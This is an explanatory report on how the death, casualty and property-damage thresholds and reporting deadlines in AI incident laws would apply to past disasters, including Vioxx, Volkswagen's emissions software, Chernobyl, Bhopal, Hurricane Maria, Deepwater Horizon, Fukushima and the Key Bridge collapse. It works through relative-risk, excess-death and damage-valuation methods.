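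A later trial, APPROVe, did have a placebo group. It tested whether the standard dose prevented bowel polyps in 2,586 patients. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events. Allowing for time in the trial, the rate on Vioxx was 1.92 times as high, a ratio called the relative risk. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004.

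At the placebo group's rate, the Vioxx group would have had about 24 events, so the drug added about 22. The researchers had records of all 46 patients who had events but could not tell which of them would have stayed well without Vioxx. Deaths that can be estimated this way but not traced to particular people are called statistical deaths.

### From relative risk to excess cases

The same subtraction works for a whole country:

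excess cases = exposed people × baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)

Baseline risk is the chance of illness without the product. Because people took Vioxx for different lengths of time, the calculation measures exposure in person-years. One person-year is one person taking the drug for a year, or two people taking it for six months each.

David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, gave the best-known estimate to a Senate committee. In his *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he said that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. American pharmacies had filled 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions, 17.6% of them for the high dose. Graham's range implies that an average prescription lasted about 25 days, which gives 7.3 million person-years. From the two trials he took a relative risk of 2 for the standard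 dose and 5 for the high dose. The low end of his range uses a baseline of 7.9 cases per 1,000 person-years:

- standard dose: 6.02 million × 0.0079 × (2 − 1) ≈ 47,600
- high dose: 1.29 million × 0.0079 × (5 − 1) ≈ 40,800

The total is about 88,000, or about 139,000 with the highest baseline from other studies of similar patients, 12.4 per 1,000. Graham thought that 30% to 40% of these people had probably died, or roughly 26,000 to 56,000.

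### Objections to the estimate

Ten patients died in each arm of the APPROVe trial. Five patients on Vioxx and four on placebo died of heart attacks or sudden cardiac death. The extra heart attacks on Vioxx were nearly all non-fatal. With so few deaths, the trial can't rule out a doubling of cardiac deaths, but it doesn't show one either. Graham's estimate of the death toll therefore depends on how often heart attacks are fatal in general.

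In the APPROVe trial, the Vioxx and placebo groups had similar rates of cardiovascular events for the first 18 months. Many users took Vioxx for far less time than that, so a relative risk of 2 from the first day could be much too high. However, the trial had few early events, and its final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), was compatible with an early rise in risk.

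The fivefold figure for the high dose comes from a comparison with naproxen, so it is too high if naproxen protected the heart. That dose accounts for almost half of Graham's total. His own study of patients at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, found no sign that naproxen was protective.

Studies outside the trials found lower risks. The Kaiser study also produced a much smaller estimate of the toll. Graham's FDA memo put it at 27,785 cases between 1999 and 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). He told the senators that this figure was "extremely conservative". A British study, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, found a relative risk of only 1.18 for major cardiovascular events in current users compared with past users.

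The table converts each estimate into deaths by assuming that 27% of cases were fatal, as among the Kaiser patients. The last row is only a rough guide because it applies the British relative risk to American heart attack rates.

| Source of the relative risk | Excess US cases | Deaths at 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's trials (2 and 5) | 88,000–139,000 | 24,000–38,000 |
| Kaiser patients, 1999–2003 | 27,785 | 7,500 |
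| British patients (1.18) | 10,000–16,000 | 2,800–4,400 |

The estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, but the lowest is still over fifty times the death threshold. With 7.3 million person-years of use, a relative risk of about 1.003, too small for any practical trial to detect, would have added more than fifty deaths.

### How the courts handled Vioxx

A patient who sues must normally show that the drug more likely than not caused the harm. If the extra cases are simply added to those that would have happened anyway, relative risk gives the probability:

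chance that the drug caused a given case = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

At a relative risk of 2, the chance that the drug caused a patient's heart attack or stroke is exactly one half. The relative risk in the APPROVe trial was 1.92, which gives a chance of 48%, so an average patient in the Vioxx group who had a heart attack or stroke would narrowly fail a more-likely-than-not test.

Texas courts require this doubling of risk. The Supreme Court of Texas illustrated the rule in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011) with an example from an earlier case. If a disease affects six in 1,000 people without a drug and nine in 1,000 with it, the drug probably did not cause any particular case. The drug becomes the probable cause only when more than twelve in 1,000 people taking it get the disease. The court also requires at least two sound studies of people whose dose and length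 of use resembled the patient's.

Leonel Garza, who was 71 and had a long history of heart disease, died in 2001 after taking the standard dose for 25 days. A jury awarded his family $32 million, which a state cap on damages cut to about $7.75 million. The Supreme Court of Texas then ruled that the family should receive nothing. The VIGOR trial had tested double his dose for a median of nine months, and the APPROVe trial had found no clear difference before 18 months.

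The formula can understate a drug's part in an illness. If Vioxx brought forward a heart attack that the patient would otherwise have had a year later, a three-year trial would count no extra case, even though the drug had harmed the patient. Some other American courts accept a relative risk below 2 if the patient has further evidence.

ABA Journal's *Texas Appeals Court Overturns Vioxx Verdict* reports that Merck had won ten trials and lost four by the time an appeal court first overturned the Garza verdict. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining claims. Claimants had to show a heart attack or stroke, a minimum number of pills and recent use. Nobody had to decide which heart attacks the drug had caused, so the number of successful claims is not a count of its victims, unlike GM's 124 accepted deaths. The settlement puts Vioxx above a billion dollars, even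 though the drug caused no property damage.

### Products whose victims doctors could identify

Other medical products have left evidence in the patient's body or in the bottle.

| Product | Deaths | Evidence linking patients to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections from a Massachusetts pharmacy, 2012 | 64 | A fungus that rarely infects people, found in patients and in unopened vials |
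| Heparin, a blood thinner, United States, 2007–2008 | 81 reported | Sudden allergic reactions or falls in blood pressure, and a contaminant in the drug |
| Cough syrups, Gambia, 2022 | About 70 children | Kidney failure, and toxic solvents in the syrups |
| Infected blood, United Kingdom, 1970s to early 1990s | About 3,000 | HIV or hepatitis C infection, and treatment records |

The pharmacy, the New England Compounding Center, shipped three contaminated lots of a steroid that doctors inject near the spine. The contaminated lots infected 753 people, many with meningitis. Doctors recognised the outbreak in September 2012, and the pharmacy recalled the lots within about ten days. Most of the patients had already received their injections by then, so nobody had a realistic chance to protect them after the first case. Under the rule suggested for the 737 MAX, the outbreak is a single incident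 and crosses the fifty-death threshold.

The heparin toll is less certain. The 81 deaths are those reported to the FDA, and many of the patients were already seriously ill, so the contaminant may not have killed all of them. The contaminant was a cheap substance that passed the standard tests because it behaved like heparin. In Gambia most victims were under five, an age at which kidney failure is rare, and doctors noticed the cluster. India's government disputed that the Indian-made syrups were to blame, although tests for the World Health Organization had found the solvents in them.

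In the British case, the number of people infected is partly an estimate. Specialist centres kept records of the roughly 1,250 people with bleeding disorders who caught HIV from contaminated clotting products. Many records no longer exist for people infected with hepatitis C through transfusions, so statisticians working for the public inquiry estimated their number at about 26,800. The government has set aside £11.8 billion for compensation, far above the billion-dollar threshold. The infections continued for about two decades despite repeated warnings, which makes it very hard to call them a single incident.

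### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. These gases react in the air to form fine particles and ozone, which increase deaths from heart and lung disease.

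Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated the deaths in four steps:

1. They multiplied the distance the cars had driven from 2008 to 2015, about 40.5 billion kilometres, by the extra pollution per kilometre. This came to 36.7 million kilograms.
2. A model of the atmosphere converted the pollution into people's exposure to particles and ozone.
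3. Earlier research on pollution and mortality converted the exposure into early deaths.
4. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs.

The median result was 59 early deaths, with a 95% range of 10 to 150, so the chance that the true figure exceeds fifty is perhaps 60%. The range leaves out some uncertainty, because the pollution figures came from road tests of just two cars and the calculation treated all fine particles as equally harmful. A second estimate, *Public health impact and economic costs of Volkswagen’s lack of compliance* (2016), gave 5 to 50 deaths for each year the cars were in use.

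Death records cannot settle the question, just as national road statistics could not reveal GM's faulty switch, because Volkswagen's software added perhaps eight deaths a year while some 2.6 million Americans died each year in this period. Beyond the 59 deaths, Barrett and colleagues forecast another 140 if the cars stayed on the road unrepaired, and estimated that a full recall during 2016 would prevent about 130 of those.

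They valued the 59 deaths at $450 million, an economic measure of what people would pay to avoid the risk, not of property damage or money anyone lost. Volkswagen's actual costs were much higher. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back cars and compensating owners, and in 2017 it agreed to another $4.3 billion in penalties. The buybacks do not count as property damage, for the same reason that the lost value of GM's recalled cars does not.

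### Whether "the death of more than 50 people" includes statistical deaths

The AI laws do not require anyone to name the dead, and the people in an estimate are real. Barrett told MIT News that roughly 60 people "have died or will die early", on average by a decade or more. Excluding estimated deaths would make the legal result depend on the type of illness. Even the lowest Vioxx estimate is about 13 times the combined toll of the steroid, heparin and cough syrup cases, but the Vioxx deaths would not count because heart attacks, unlike fungal meningitis, are common.

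The wording of the definition also supports counting these deaths, because it describes a risk, and nobody can name the victims of something that has not happened yet. The Texas court distinguished general causation, whether a product can cause an illness in a population, from specific causation, whether it caused one person's illness. A patient who sues must prove both. A state enforcing an AI law would not be acting for a particular patient, so general causation and a reliable estimate might be enough.

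The main argument against counting statistical deaths is that nobody can show any given person is among them. A developer accused of contributing to 51 named deaths can challenge each one, perhaps with a medical record, but it can challenge an estimate only by disputing the model behind it. Small risks also add up across large populations. At average American accident rates, the same Volkswagens would have been involved in about 280 road deaths by the end of 2015, nearly five times the estimate for the software. If every small added risk counted, almost any product with millions of users could cross the death threshold.

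A sensible compromise is to count statistical deaths when even the low estimates exceed fifty. Vioxx passes this test easily, but Volkswagen fails because its range starts at 10. A court might be less strict, since the usual standard in a civil case is "more likely than not". Volkswagen's estimate of 59 deaths would just meet that standard if the judge accepted the model.

The single-incident requirement would probably exclude both cases anyway. People took Vioxx for more than five years, and Merck had the VIGOR results for most of that time. Volkswagen's pollution came from hundreds of thousands of cars over seven years. Whether to count statistical deaths matters most when a single sudden event has delayed effects, such as a release of radioactive material that raises cancer rates for decades.

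## When the death count itself is disputed

A release of radioactive material can kill people within weeks and cause cancers decades later, so estimates of the Chernobyl death toll range from about 30 to 60,000. Counts for the Bhopal gas leak and Hurricane Maria also differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly for reasons other than carelessness. Researchers and officials choose different cut-off dates, and some count only people whom the disaster killed directly. They also rely on whoever certifies the cause of death and on records that may be missing. For low doses of radiation or poison, they need a model to estimate deaths from exposure.

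### Chernobyl: from 30 deaths to 60,000

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded during a safety test at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Two workers died within hours. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation syndrome, the illness caused by a very large dose of radiation, in 134 plant and emergency workers, and 28 of them died that year. Another 19 had died by 2004, some from causes unrelated to radiation. Thyroid cancer, which many children developed after drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, had killed 15 people by 2005. Counting individual deaths therefore gives a total between 30 and 64, depending on which of the later deaths are included.

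Every larger figure is a projection of cancer deaths:

projected deaths = collective dose × risk of fatal cancer per sievert

A sievert is a unit of radiation dose, and the collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, a collective dose of 1,000 sieverts gives 50 deaths. The result is the same whether 10,000 people each received 0.1 sieverts or a million people each received 0.001, which is less than most people get from natural sources in a year. This calculation uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose even at very low doses. Much of the evidence for the model comes from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan, many of whom received far higher doses. Below about 0.1 sieverts, any added cancers are too few for most studies to detect.

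| Who made the projection | People included | Projected cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UN agencies and three governments, 2005 | The 600,000 most exposed people | Up to 4,000 |
| World Health Organization, 2006 | Also about seven million others in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | Up to 9,000 |
| The UN's cancer research agency, 2006 | Most of Europe, until 2065 | 16,000 (6,700 to 38,000) |
| Two scientists working for a Green politician, 2006 | The whole world | 30,000 to 60,000 |

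The projections differ mainly in how many people they include. The last one multiplies a collective dose of 600,000 sieverts by a risk of 5% or 10%. Most of that dose consists of tiny amounts spread over hundreds of millions of people, so if small doses are harmless, most of the projected deaths would not occur. The UN's scientific committee on radiation declined to project deaths at low doses because it considered the uncertainty unacceptable.

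Death records are unlikely to settle the death count. More than 100,000 of the 600,000 most exposed people would have died of cancer anyway, so even 4,000 extra deaths would raise the group's cancer deaths by less than 4%.

If the linear model is roughly right, even the low estimates of Chernobyl's death toll exceed fifty, which meets the test suggested for Vioxx. Chernobyl crosses the casualty threshold without any model, because 134 people had acute radiation syndrome.

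### Bhopal: deaths that nobody recorded

Late on December 2, 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid used to make pesticides, at the Bhopal plant of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The reaction heated the tank, and about 40 tonnes of gas escaped over crowded neighbourhoods where people were asleep. More than 500,000 people breathed some of it.

The first official count of deaths from the 1984 Bhopal gas leak was 2,259. The state government later confirmed 3,787. In 2010, the Indian government gave a figure of 5,295 when it asked the country's Supreme Court for more compensation. Yet by 2003 officials had paid the families of 15,310 dead people. The 2003 figure appears to include people whom officials had classed as injured and who died later. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 in the following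 20 years.

Many victims lived in informal settlements beside the plant, where nobody had a full list of residents. Families and volunteers buried or cremated bodies quickly, often without death certificates, so some investigators relied on indirect evidence such as sales of burial shrouds. Deaths in later years are hard to attribute to the gas. It damaged people's lungs, but tuberculosis and smoke also cause lung disease in poor Indian neighbourhoods, and few families had medical records good enough to separate the causes.

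The death count affected how much Union Carbide paid. The company settled for $470 million in 1989, about $1.2 billion at today's prices, when the court assumed roughly 3,000 deaths. The Supreme Court refused to reopen the settlement in 2023. Bhopal far exceeds the fifty-death threshold whichever death count is right, and it exceeds the casualty threshold by even more because a government affidavit listed about 3,900 severe and permanent disabilities.

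### Hurricane Maria: from 64 deaths to 2,975

Much of Hurricane Maria's death toll followed the collapse of Puerto Rico's power grid and medical services, though the hurricane itself was not a technological failure. The storm struck on September 20, 2017. The government's death count reached 64 in December and stayed there until the following August.

That figure included only deaths that officials had certified as caused by the hurricane. The Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm each one, which meant bringing the body to San Juan or sending an examiner to it. Under federal guidance, a storm's toll should include people who die because it cuts off medical care, as well as those killed by flying debris. But most doctors had no training in completing death certificates, according to George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María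 in Puerto Rico*. Some were reluctant to blame the hurricane because they thought the judgement subjective or feared legal liability. If a patient died after their oxygen machine stopped in the blackout, the certificate might list only lung disease.

Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, a Harvard-led team, tried to estimate deaths without using death certificates. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018) describes their survey of 3,299 randomly chosen households, which asked who had lived there and who had died. Among 9,522 people, 38 had died between the hurricane and the end of 2017. At the 2016 death rate, about 23 would have died, so the estimate for the whole island rests on roughly 15 extra deaths.

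Scaling those 15 deaths up to the island's population gives an estimate of 4,645, with a 95% interval of 793 to 8,498. One more death in the sample would have raised the estimate by more than 300. The survey missed people who had lived alone and died, and correcting for them raised the estimate to 5,740. Relatives blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or interrupted medical care.

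George Washington University, working for the Puerto Rican government, used death registrations instead. On August 28, 2018, it estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September to February, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290, and the government adopted that figure. The two studies are consistent, because 2,975 lies well inside the survey's much wider interval. Many headlines reported 4,645 without the interval, which made the estimate look like a count.

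### How the baseline changes the result

Excess deaths are the deaths observed in a period minus the number expected without the event. For example, Puerto Rico's excess deaths can be calculated from monthly death registrations, using the 2013 to 2016 average as the expected number.

| Month | Deaths in 2017 | Average, 2013–2016 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,928 | 2,399 | 529 |
| October | 3,040 | 2,514 | 526 |
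| November | 2,671 | 2,418 | 253 |
| December | 2,820 | 2,701 | 119 |
| Total | 11,459 | 10,032 | 1,427 |

According to *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (2020), the total of 1,427 matches a figure the Puerto Rican government published in 2018 with little information on its method. Other baselines give different estimates of excess deaths from the same 11,459 deaths.

| Baseline for September to December | Expected deaths | Excess deaths |
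|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the normal range for each month | 10,320 | 1,139 |
| Same months of 2016 | 10,062 | 1,397 |
| Average of 2013–2016 | 10,032 | 1,427 |
| Middle of the normal range for each month | 9,916 | 1,543 |
| Adjusted for people who left the island | 9,277 | 2,182 |

The normal ranges in the table come from a research letter by demographers Alexis Santos-Lozada and Jeffrey Howard. HealthDay (2018) gives their expected deaths for each month, which add up to 9,916. Their published estimate of 1,139 excess deaths counts only deaths above the upper end of each month's range. This guards against mistaking chance for a hurricane effect, but it makes the estimate too low on average. It also gives December no excess deaths.

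Adjusting for population changes the estimate the most. George Washington University estimated that the island had about 8% fewer inhabitants in February 2018 than in September 2017. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so the baseline has to fall. (The university's own result for these four months, 2,098, differs from the table's because it counted 84 fewer deaths.) Its researchers later reported that without the population adjustment, the estimate for September to February would have been 1,191 instead of 2,975.

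A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the university had publicised only the larger of its two scenarios. The size of the adjustment for departures is open to question, though ignoring them would be a worse mistake. In the Harvard survey, the median age of people who left or went missing was 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died. Young people rarely die, so removing them from the population should lower the expected number of deaths only slightly. The university's model accounted for age, but only in three broad bands.

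The cut-off date matters nearly as much. With the same method, the university estimated 1,271 excess deaths by the end of October, 2,098 by the end of December and 2,975 by the end of February. *Estimating mortality rates in Puerto Rico after hurricane María* (Irizarry, 2018) found that the death rate stayed about 10% above normal until after December.

The disagreement continued after 2018. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, compared the six months after the storm with the same months a year earlier and found 1,650 more deaths. They did not adjust that figure for people who left the island, and they cite a review of earlier studies that puts the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 with that adjustment.

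### When a dispute matters to a threshold

Every estimate for Maria is above the fifty-death threshold, including the official 64, and the lowest Bhopal count is about 45 times the threshold. The disputes over these two disasters matter to families, courts and historians, but they don't change whether either disaster crosses the threshold. Chernobyl crosses it only if the count includes deaths after 1986.

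The counting method can decide whether a disaster crosses the death threshold when certified deaths are near or below fifty. The 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor in north-west England killed nobody at the time. In 1988, the British government estimated that its fallout would cause about 100 deaths, but later studies found no such rise in cancer. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 killed 31 people by the official count and about 440 by an excess-death estimate. The method doesn't change the result for Winter Storm Uri in Texas in 2021, because both the official count and the excess-death estimates are well above fifty. The result for Fukushima depends on whether deaths from the evacuation count as part of the nuclear accident.

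Excess-death estimates are least useful for disasters near the fifty-death threshold. Puerto Rico normally has about 75 deaths a day, and that number varies by about nine by chance, so 51 extra deaths on one day would stand out. Over 30 days, the normal total is 2,250 and the random variation is about 47, so the same 51 deaths would be hard to distinguish from chance. For a slow disaster near the threshold, investigators have to review individual deaths, as GM's compensation fund did.

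### Counts that take years and reports due in days

The death tolls of these three disasters took far longer to settle than the AI laws' reporting deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

| Disaster | Early official or reported toll | Time to an agreed count |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | At least 410 after about a day | None after more than 40 years |
| Chernobyl | 2 in the first days, 9 after 18 days | Immediate deaths within months; no agreement on later ones |
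| Hurricane Maria | 34 after 13 days | 11 months to the official estimate |

Bhopal would have crossed the fifty-death threshold on the first day. Maria's official death count was still below fifty when California's 15-day deadline would have passed, and did not exceed fifty until about five weeks after the storm. Chernobyl's acknowledged deaths were also far below fifty at both deadlines, but the Soviet government had by then admitted that about 200 people were in hospital with radiation sickness, which was enough to cross the casualty threshold.

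Excess-death estimates would not have been faster for Maria, because deaths were registered late. In early November 2017, officials had registered 2,119 deaths for October, according to Talking Points Memo's *Puerto Rico Saw 117 Deaths Per Day In Two Weeks*, about 10% fewer than in October 2016. The October total later rose to 3,040. The early figures therefore gave no sign of the more than 500 excess deaths that the hurricane caused that month. Early tolls can also be too high, as at Bandar Abbas.

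California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer could argue that it has not discovered harm on the statutory scale until the count passes fifty, which would have delayed a report on Maria by about five weeks. That reading would defeat the purpose of a short deadline. It is safer for a developer to report as soon as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries are plausible, and to correct the figure later.

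## Industrial disasters with few deaths and costs in the billions

The 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and injured 17, so it crosses neither the fifty-death threshold nor the casualty threshold. The death toll is undisputed, but it is harder to determine how much of the cost, more than $60 billion, was property damage. The same difficulty arises for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge. The Fukushima nuclear accident cost more than the other four combined, and its death toll depends on whether deaths caused by the evacuation are counted.

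### What a reported cost contains

A narrow reading of "damage to, or loss of, property" covers only things that somebody owns and that the disaster physically harmed, destroyed or took away. A broader reading adds harm to public waters and wildlife, and the broadest also includes lost income.

| Part of the cost | Example | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned things damaged or lost | A sunken rig, spilled oil | Counts | Counts |
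| Clean-up | Skimming oil, scrubbing beaches | Only where it repairs owned property | Counts |
| Harm to natural resources | Dead fish, polluted water | Does not count | Counts |
| Lost income | A fishing crew's lost catch | Does not count | May count |
| Fines and penalties | Pollution penalties | Does not count | Does not count |
| Improvements | A stronger replacement bridge | Does not count | Does not count |

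Clean-up costs are the hardest to classify. Scrubbing oil off a beach repairs the beach, and courts often measure property damage by the cost of repair, though many cap it at the property's fall in value. Skimming oil from the open sea mostly prevents further damage. Companies rarely report the two costs separately.

### Deepwater Horizon: from $62.6 billion to about $1 billion

The oil company BP had hired the rig from its owner, Transocean, to drill a well almost a mile below the surface. The disaster happened in four steps on April 20, 2010:

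1. Cement at the bottom of the well failed to keep out oil and gas.
2. The crew misread a pressure test and began replacing the heavy drilling fluid in the well with seawater, which was too light to hold the gas down.
3. Gas rose to the rig and exploded.
4. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well.

The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. A BP subsidiary's convictions over the disaster include eleven counts of seaman's manslaughter, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (2014).

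In its results for 2016, BP put the cumulative cost of the spill at $62.6 billion before tax. Later charges took the total past $65 billion, and the company paid another $1.2 billion towards its settlements in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *BP Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The table breaks down the 2016 total. The clean-up figure comes from Natural Gas World. The figures for natural resources and the Gulf states combine the payments scheduled in BP's *Gulf of Mexico oil spill Government settlements* with what the company had already paid.

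| Part of BP's cost | Amount | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Response and clean-up | $14.3 billion | Only repairs to owned property |
| Natural resource damages | About $8.8 billion | Does not count |
| Clean Water Act penalty | $5.5 billion | Does not count |
| Economic claims by the Gulf states | About $5 billion | Does not count |
| Criminal settlement | $4 billion | Does not count |
| Private claims, legal costs and everything else | About $25 billion | Only the claims for damaged property |
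| Total at the end of 2016 | $62.6 billion | |

The private-claims row is the remainder after subtracting the other rows, and it is net of more than $5 billion that BP's partners and contractors paid the company. Most of it is compensation for lost income. BP set aside $2.3 billion for the seafood trade alone, including fishing crews.

The rig does not appear in BP's total because Transocean owned it. Transocean's insurers paid $560 million for it, so the rig alone falls short of the billion-dollar threshold, unlike the much larger Piper Alpha platform. Two other losses belong on the narrow list. A federal judge found that about 3.19 million barrels of oil had entered the Gulf, worth roughly $250 million at the prices of that summer. BP had also spent about $150 million on the well:

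$560 million + $250 million + $150 million = $960 million

Owners of coastal land and wetlands received a few hundred million dollars more through a court-supervised settlement. Some of that land never had oil on it, but counting even a small part of the money would bring the total to a billion dollars. American consumer prices have risen by about half since 2010, so the rig, oil and well would come to about $1.4 billion in today's dollars.

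Deepwater Horizon therefore crosses the property threshold even on the narrow reading, but only just. About 98% of its cost falls outside that reading.

### *Exxon Valdez*: a cheap ship and an expensive shore

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The grounding killed nobody. The NTSB put the damage to the ship at $25 million and the value of the lost cargo at $3.4 million, a total of less than $80 million at today's prices.

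The Exxon Valdez oil spill cost Exxon a little over $4 billion, more than a hundred times the loss of ship and cargo. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on clean-up. It paid $900 million to settle civil claims by the federal and Alaskan governments, mostly to restore natural resources, and $125 million in criminal fines and restitution. A jury awarded fishing crews and other Alaskans $5 billion in punitive damages, which the US Supreme Court cut to $507.5 million in 2008. Exxon also paid them about the same amount in compensation for their losses.

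The $900 million was negotiated, so it is weak evidence of what the harm to nature was worth. Economists working for Alaska tried to measure that directly by asking American households how much extra tax they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was about $31, or $2.8 billion across about 91 million households, most of which had never seen Prince William Sound and had lost no property.

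On the narrow reading, the result depends on how a court would value the damage to the shoreline. Oil reached about 1,300 miles of coast, much of it owned by the state, the federal government or companies owned by Alaska Natives. If a court measured the damage by the cost of cleaning those beaches, the spill would probably cross the property threshold. The fall in their market value would be much smaller, because few people buy remote beaches.

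### Three Mile Island: a new reactor destroyed

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when pumps supplying water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open, letting out cooling water. A control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so operators believed it had closed. They thought the system contained too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor core melted.

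The thick building around the reactor held in nearly all the radioactive material. About two million people nearby received an average dose of roughly 0.00001 sieverts, which gives a collective dose of 20 sieverts. The linear model used for Chernobyl would predict one extra cancer death:

20 sieverts × 5% per sievert = 1 death

Nobody could detect a single extra death among two million people, and nobody died in the accident itself.

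Three Mile Island Unit 2 had cost about $700 million to build and had been in commercial service for only three months when the accident happened in 1979. The cleanup took 14 years and cost nearly $1 billion, bringing the total to about $1.7 billion, not counting the cost of buying electricity elsewhere. The reactor's value was below the billion-dollar property threshold in 1979, but it would be more than $3 billion at today's prices, so the same accident now would cross the threshold.

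### Fukushima: the evacuation and the death toll

The earthquake of March 11, 2011, cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid. Its operating reactors shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and needs constant cooling. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the emergency generators. The fuel in three reactors overheated and melted, and hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in several buildings. The authorities ordered people within 20 kilometres to leave.

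The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident. In 2018 it accepted that a worker's fatal lung cancer was linked to his exposure at the plant, and his family received compensation. Two other workers drowned there when the tsunami struck, but the wave would have killed them even if the reactors had stayed intact.

The evacuation killed far more people. Staff and soldiers moved frail patients from a hospital and a nursing home near the plant on long bus journeys, some without medical care. Prosecutors later charged three former executives of the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), over 44 deaths, mostly of patients, and 13 injuries. The courts acquitted all three because the judges were not convinced the executives could have foreseen such a large tsunami. The 44 deaths fall short of the fifty-death threshold, though together with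 seven serious injuries they would cross the casualty threshold.

The official count is much larger, at more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture. It covers deaths that local panels have attributed to the disaster's effects, such as exhaustion, interrupted treatment or suicide. Some of the victims had fled the earthquake or tsunami rather than the radiation. But neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed several times as many people, has certified fewer than 1,000 such deaths, which suggests that the nuclear evacuation accounts for a large share of Fukushima's.

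The plant contributed to the evacuation deaths, since nobody would have ordered the evacuation if the reactors had stayed intact. This holds even if, as a defendant could argue, the officials who ordered and organised the evacuation caused the deaths and a better plan would have saved many of the victims. The Fukushima accident therefore crosses the fifty-death threshold, even though only one certified death resulted from radiation.

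In December 2023 the Japanese government raised its estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident to 23.4 trillion yen, about $160 billion. This includes 9.2 trillion yen for compensation, 8 trillion for dismantling the plant, 4 trillion for decontaminating land and 2.2 trillion for storing the soil. TEPCO's compensation includes more than a trillion yen, roughly $9 billion at the exchange rates of the time, for homes, land and belongings that evacuees could no longer use or sell. Radioactive caesium had settled on roofs and soil, so this was physical damage, unlike the lost resale value of a car with a faulty part. It is about nine times the billion-dollar threshold for property damage, and the wrecked reactors would add to it.

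### The Key Bridge: what a 47-year-old bridge was worth

Early on March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* left Baltimore and lost power as it approached the Francis Scott Key Bridge. It hit one of the bridge's piers, and the main span fell within seconds. The pilot's warning had given police just enough time to stop traffic, but eight people were still on the bridge, most of them repairing the road. Six died, and counting both survivors as injured, there were at most eight casualties.

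The NTSB traced the blackout to a loose signal wire. The wire's label was too close to its end, which kept the wire from seating properly in its connector. When the connection failed, a circuit breaker opened and the ship lost electricity. The crew restored power, but a second blackout followed because the pump supplying fuel to two of the generators did not restart automatically. Prosecutors allege that the ship should have used other pumps and would then have regained power in time. CBS News' *Judge dismisses Dali owner's lawsuit against shipbuilder over Key Bridge collapse* reports that the companies that owned and ran the ship have pleaded not guilty.

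The NTSB also called the bridge's protection "woefully inadequate", according to WTOP's *Maryland transportation officials hold firm on $5.2 billion price tag* (2026). The loose wire and the unprotected pier could both count as material contributions.

Published figures for the bridge range from $350 million to almost $9 billion.

| Measure of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Insurance payment to Maryland | $350 million |
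| Construction cost in the 1970s, at today's prices | About $0.8 billion |
| First estimate for a replacement, 2024 | $1.7 billion |
| Current estimate without the new pier protection | $3.3–4.2 billion |
| Current estimate, August 2026 | $4.3–5.2 billion |
| Contractor's figure, which Maryland rejected | Nearly $9 billion |

The insurance payment does not measure the damage because it was the policy's maximum (The Maritime Executive, *Maryland Reaches Settlement in Principle with Owner/Operator of Dali*, 2026). The current rebuilding estimate overstates the damage because it includes about $1 billion for a stronger pier protection system and a wider, taller span over the shipping channel (CBS News, *Wes Moore, Sean Duffy say "significant progress" made during Key Bridge rebuild*). Maryland officials produced the $1.7 billion figure within days, without any design work, by assuming the new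 bridge would be like the old one.

A court might also reduce the value for age. The old bridge had stood for 47 years. If it would have lasted a hundred, 53% of its life remained, and the lowest replacement figure would fall below the threshold:

$1.7 billion × 53% ≈ $0.9 billion

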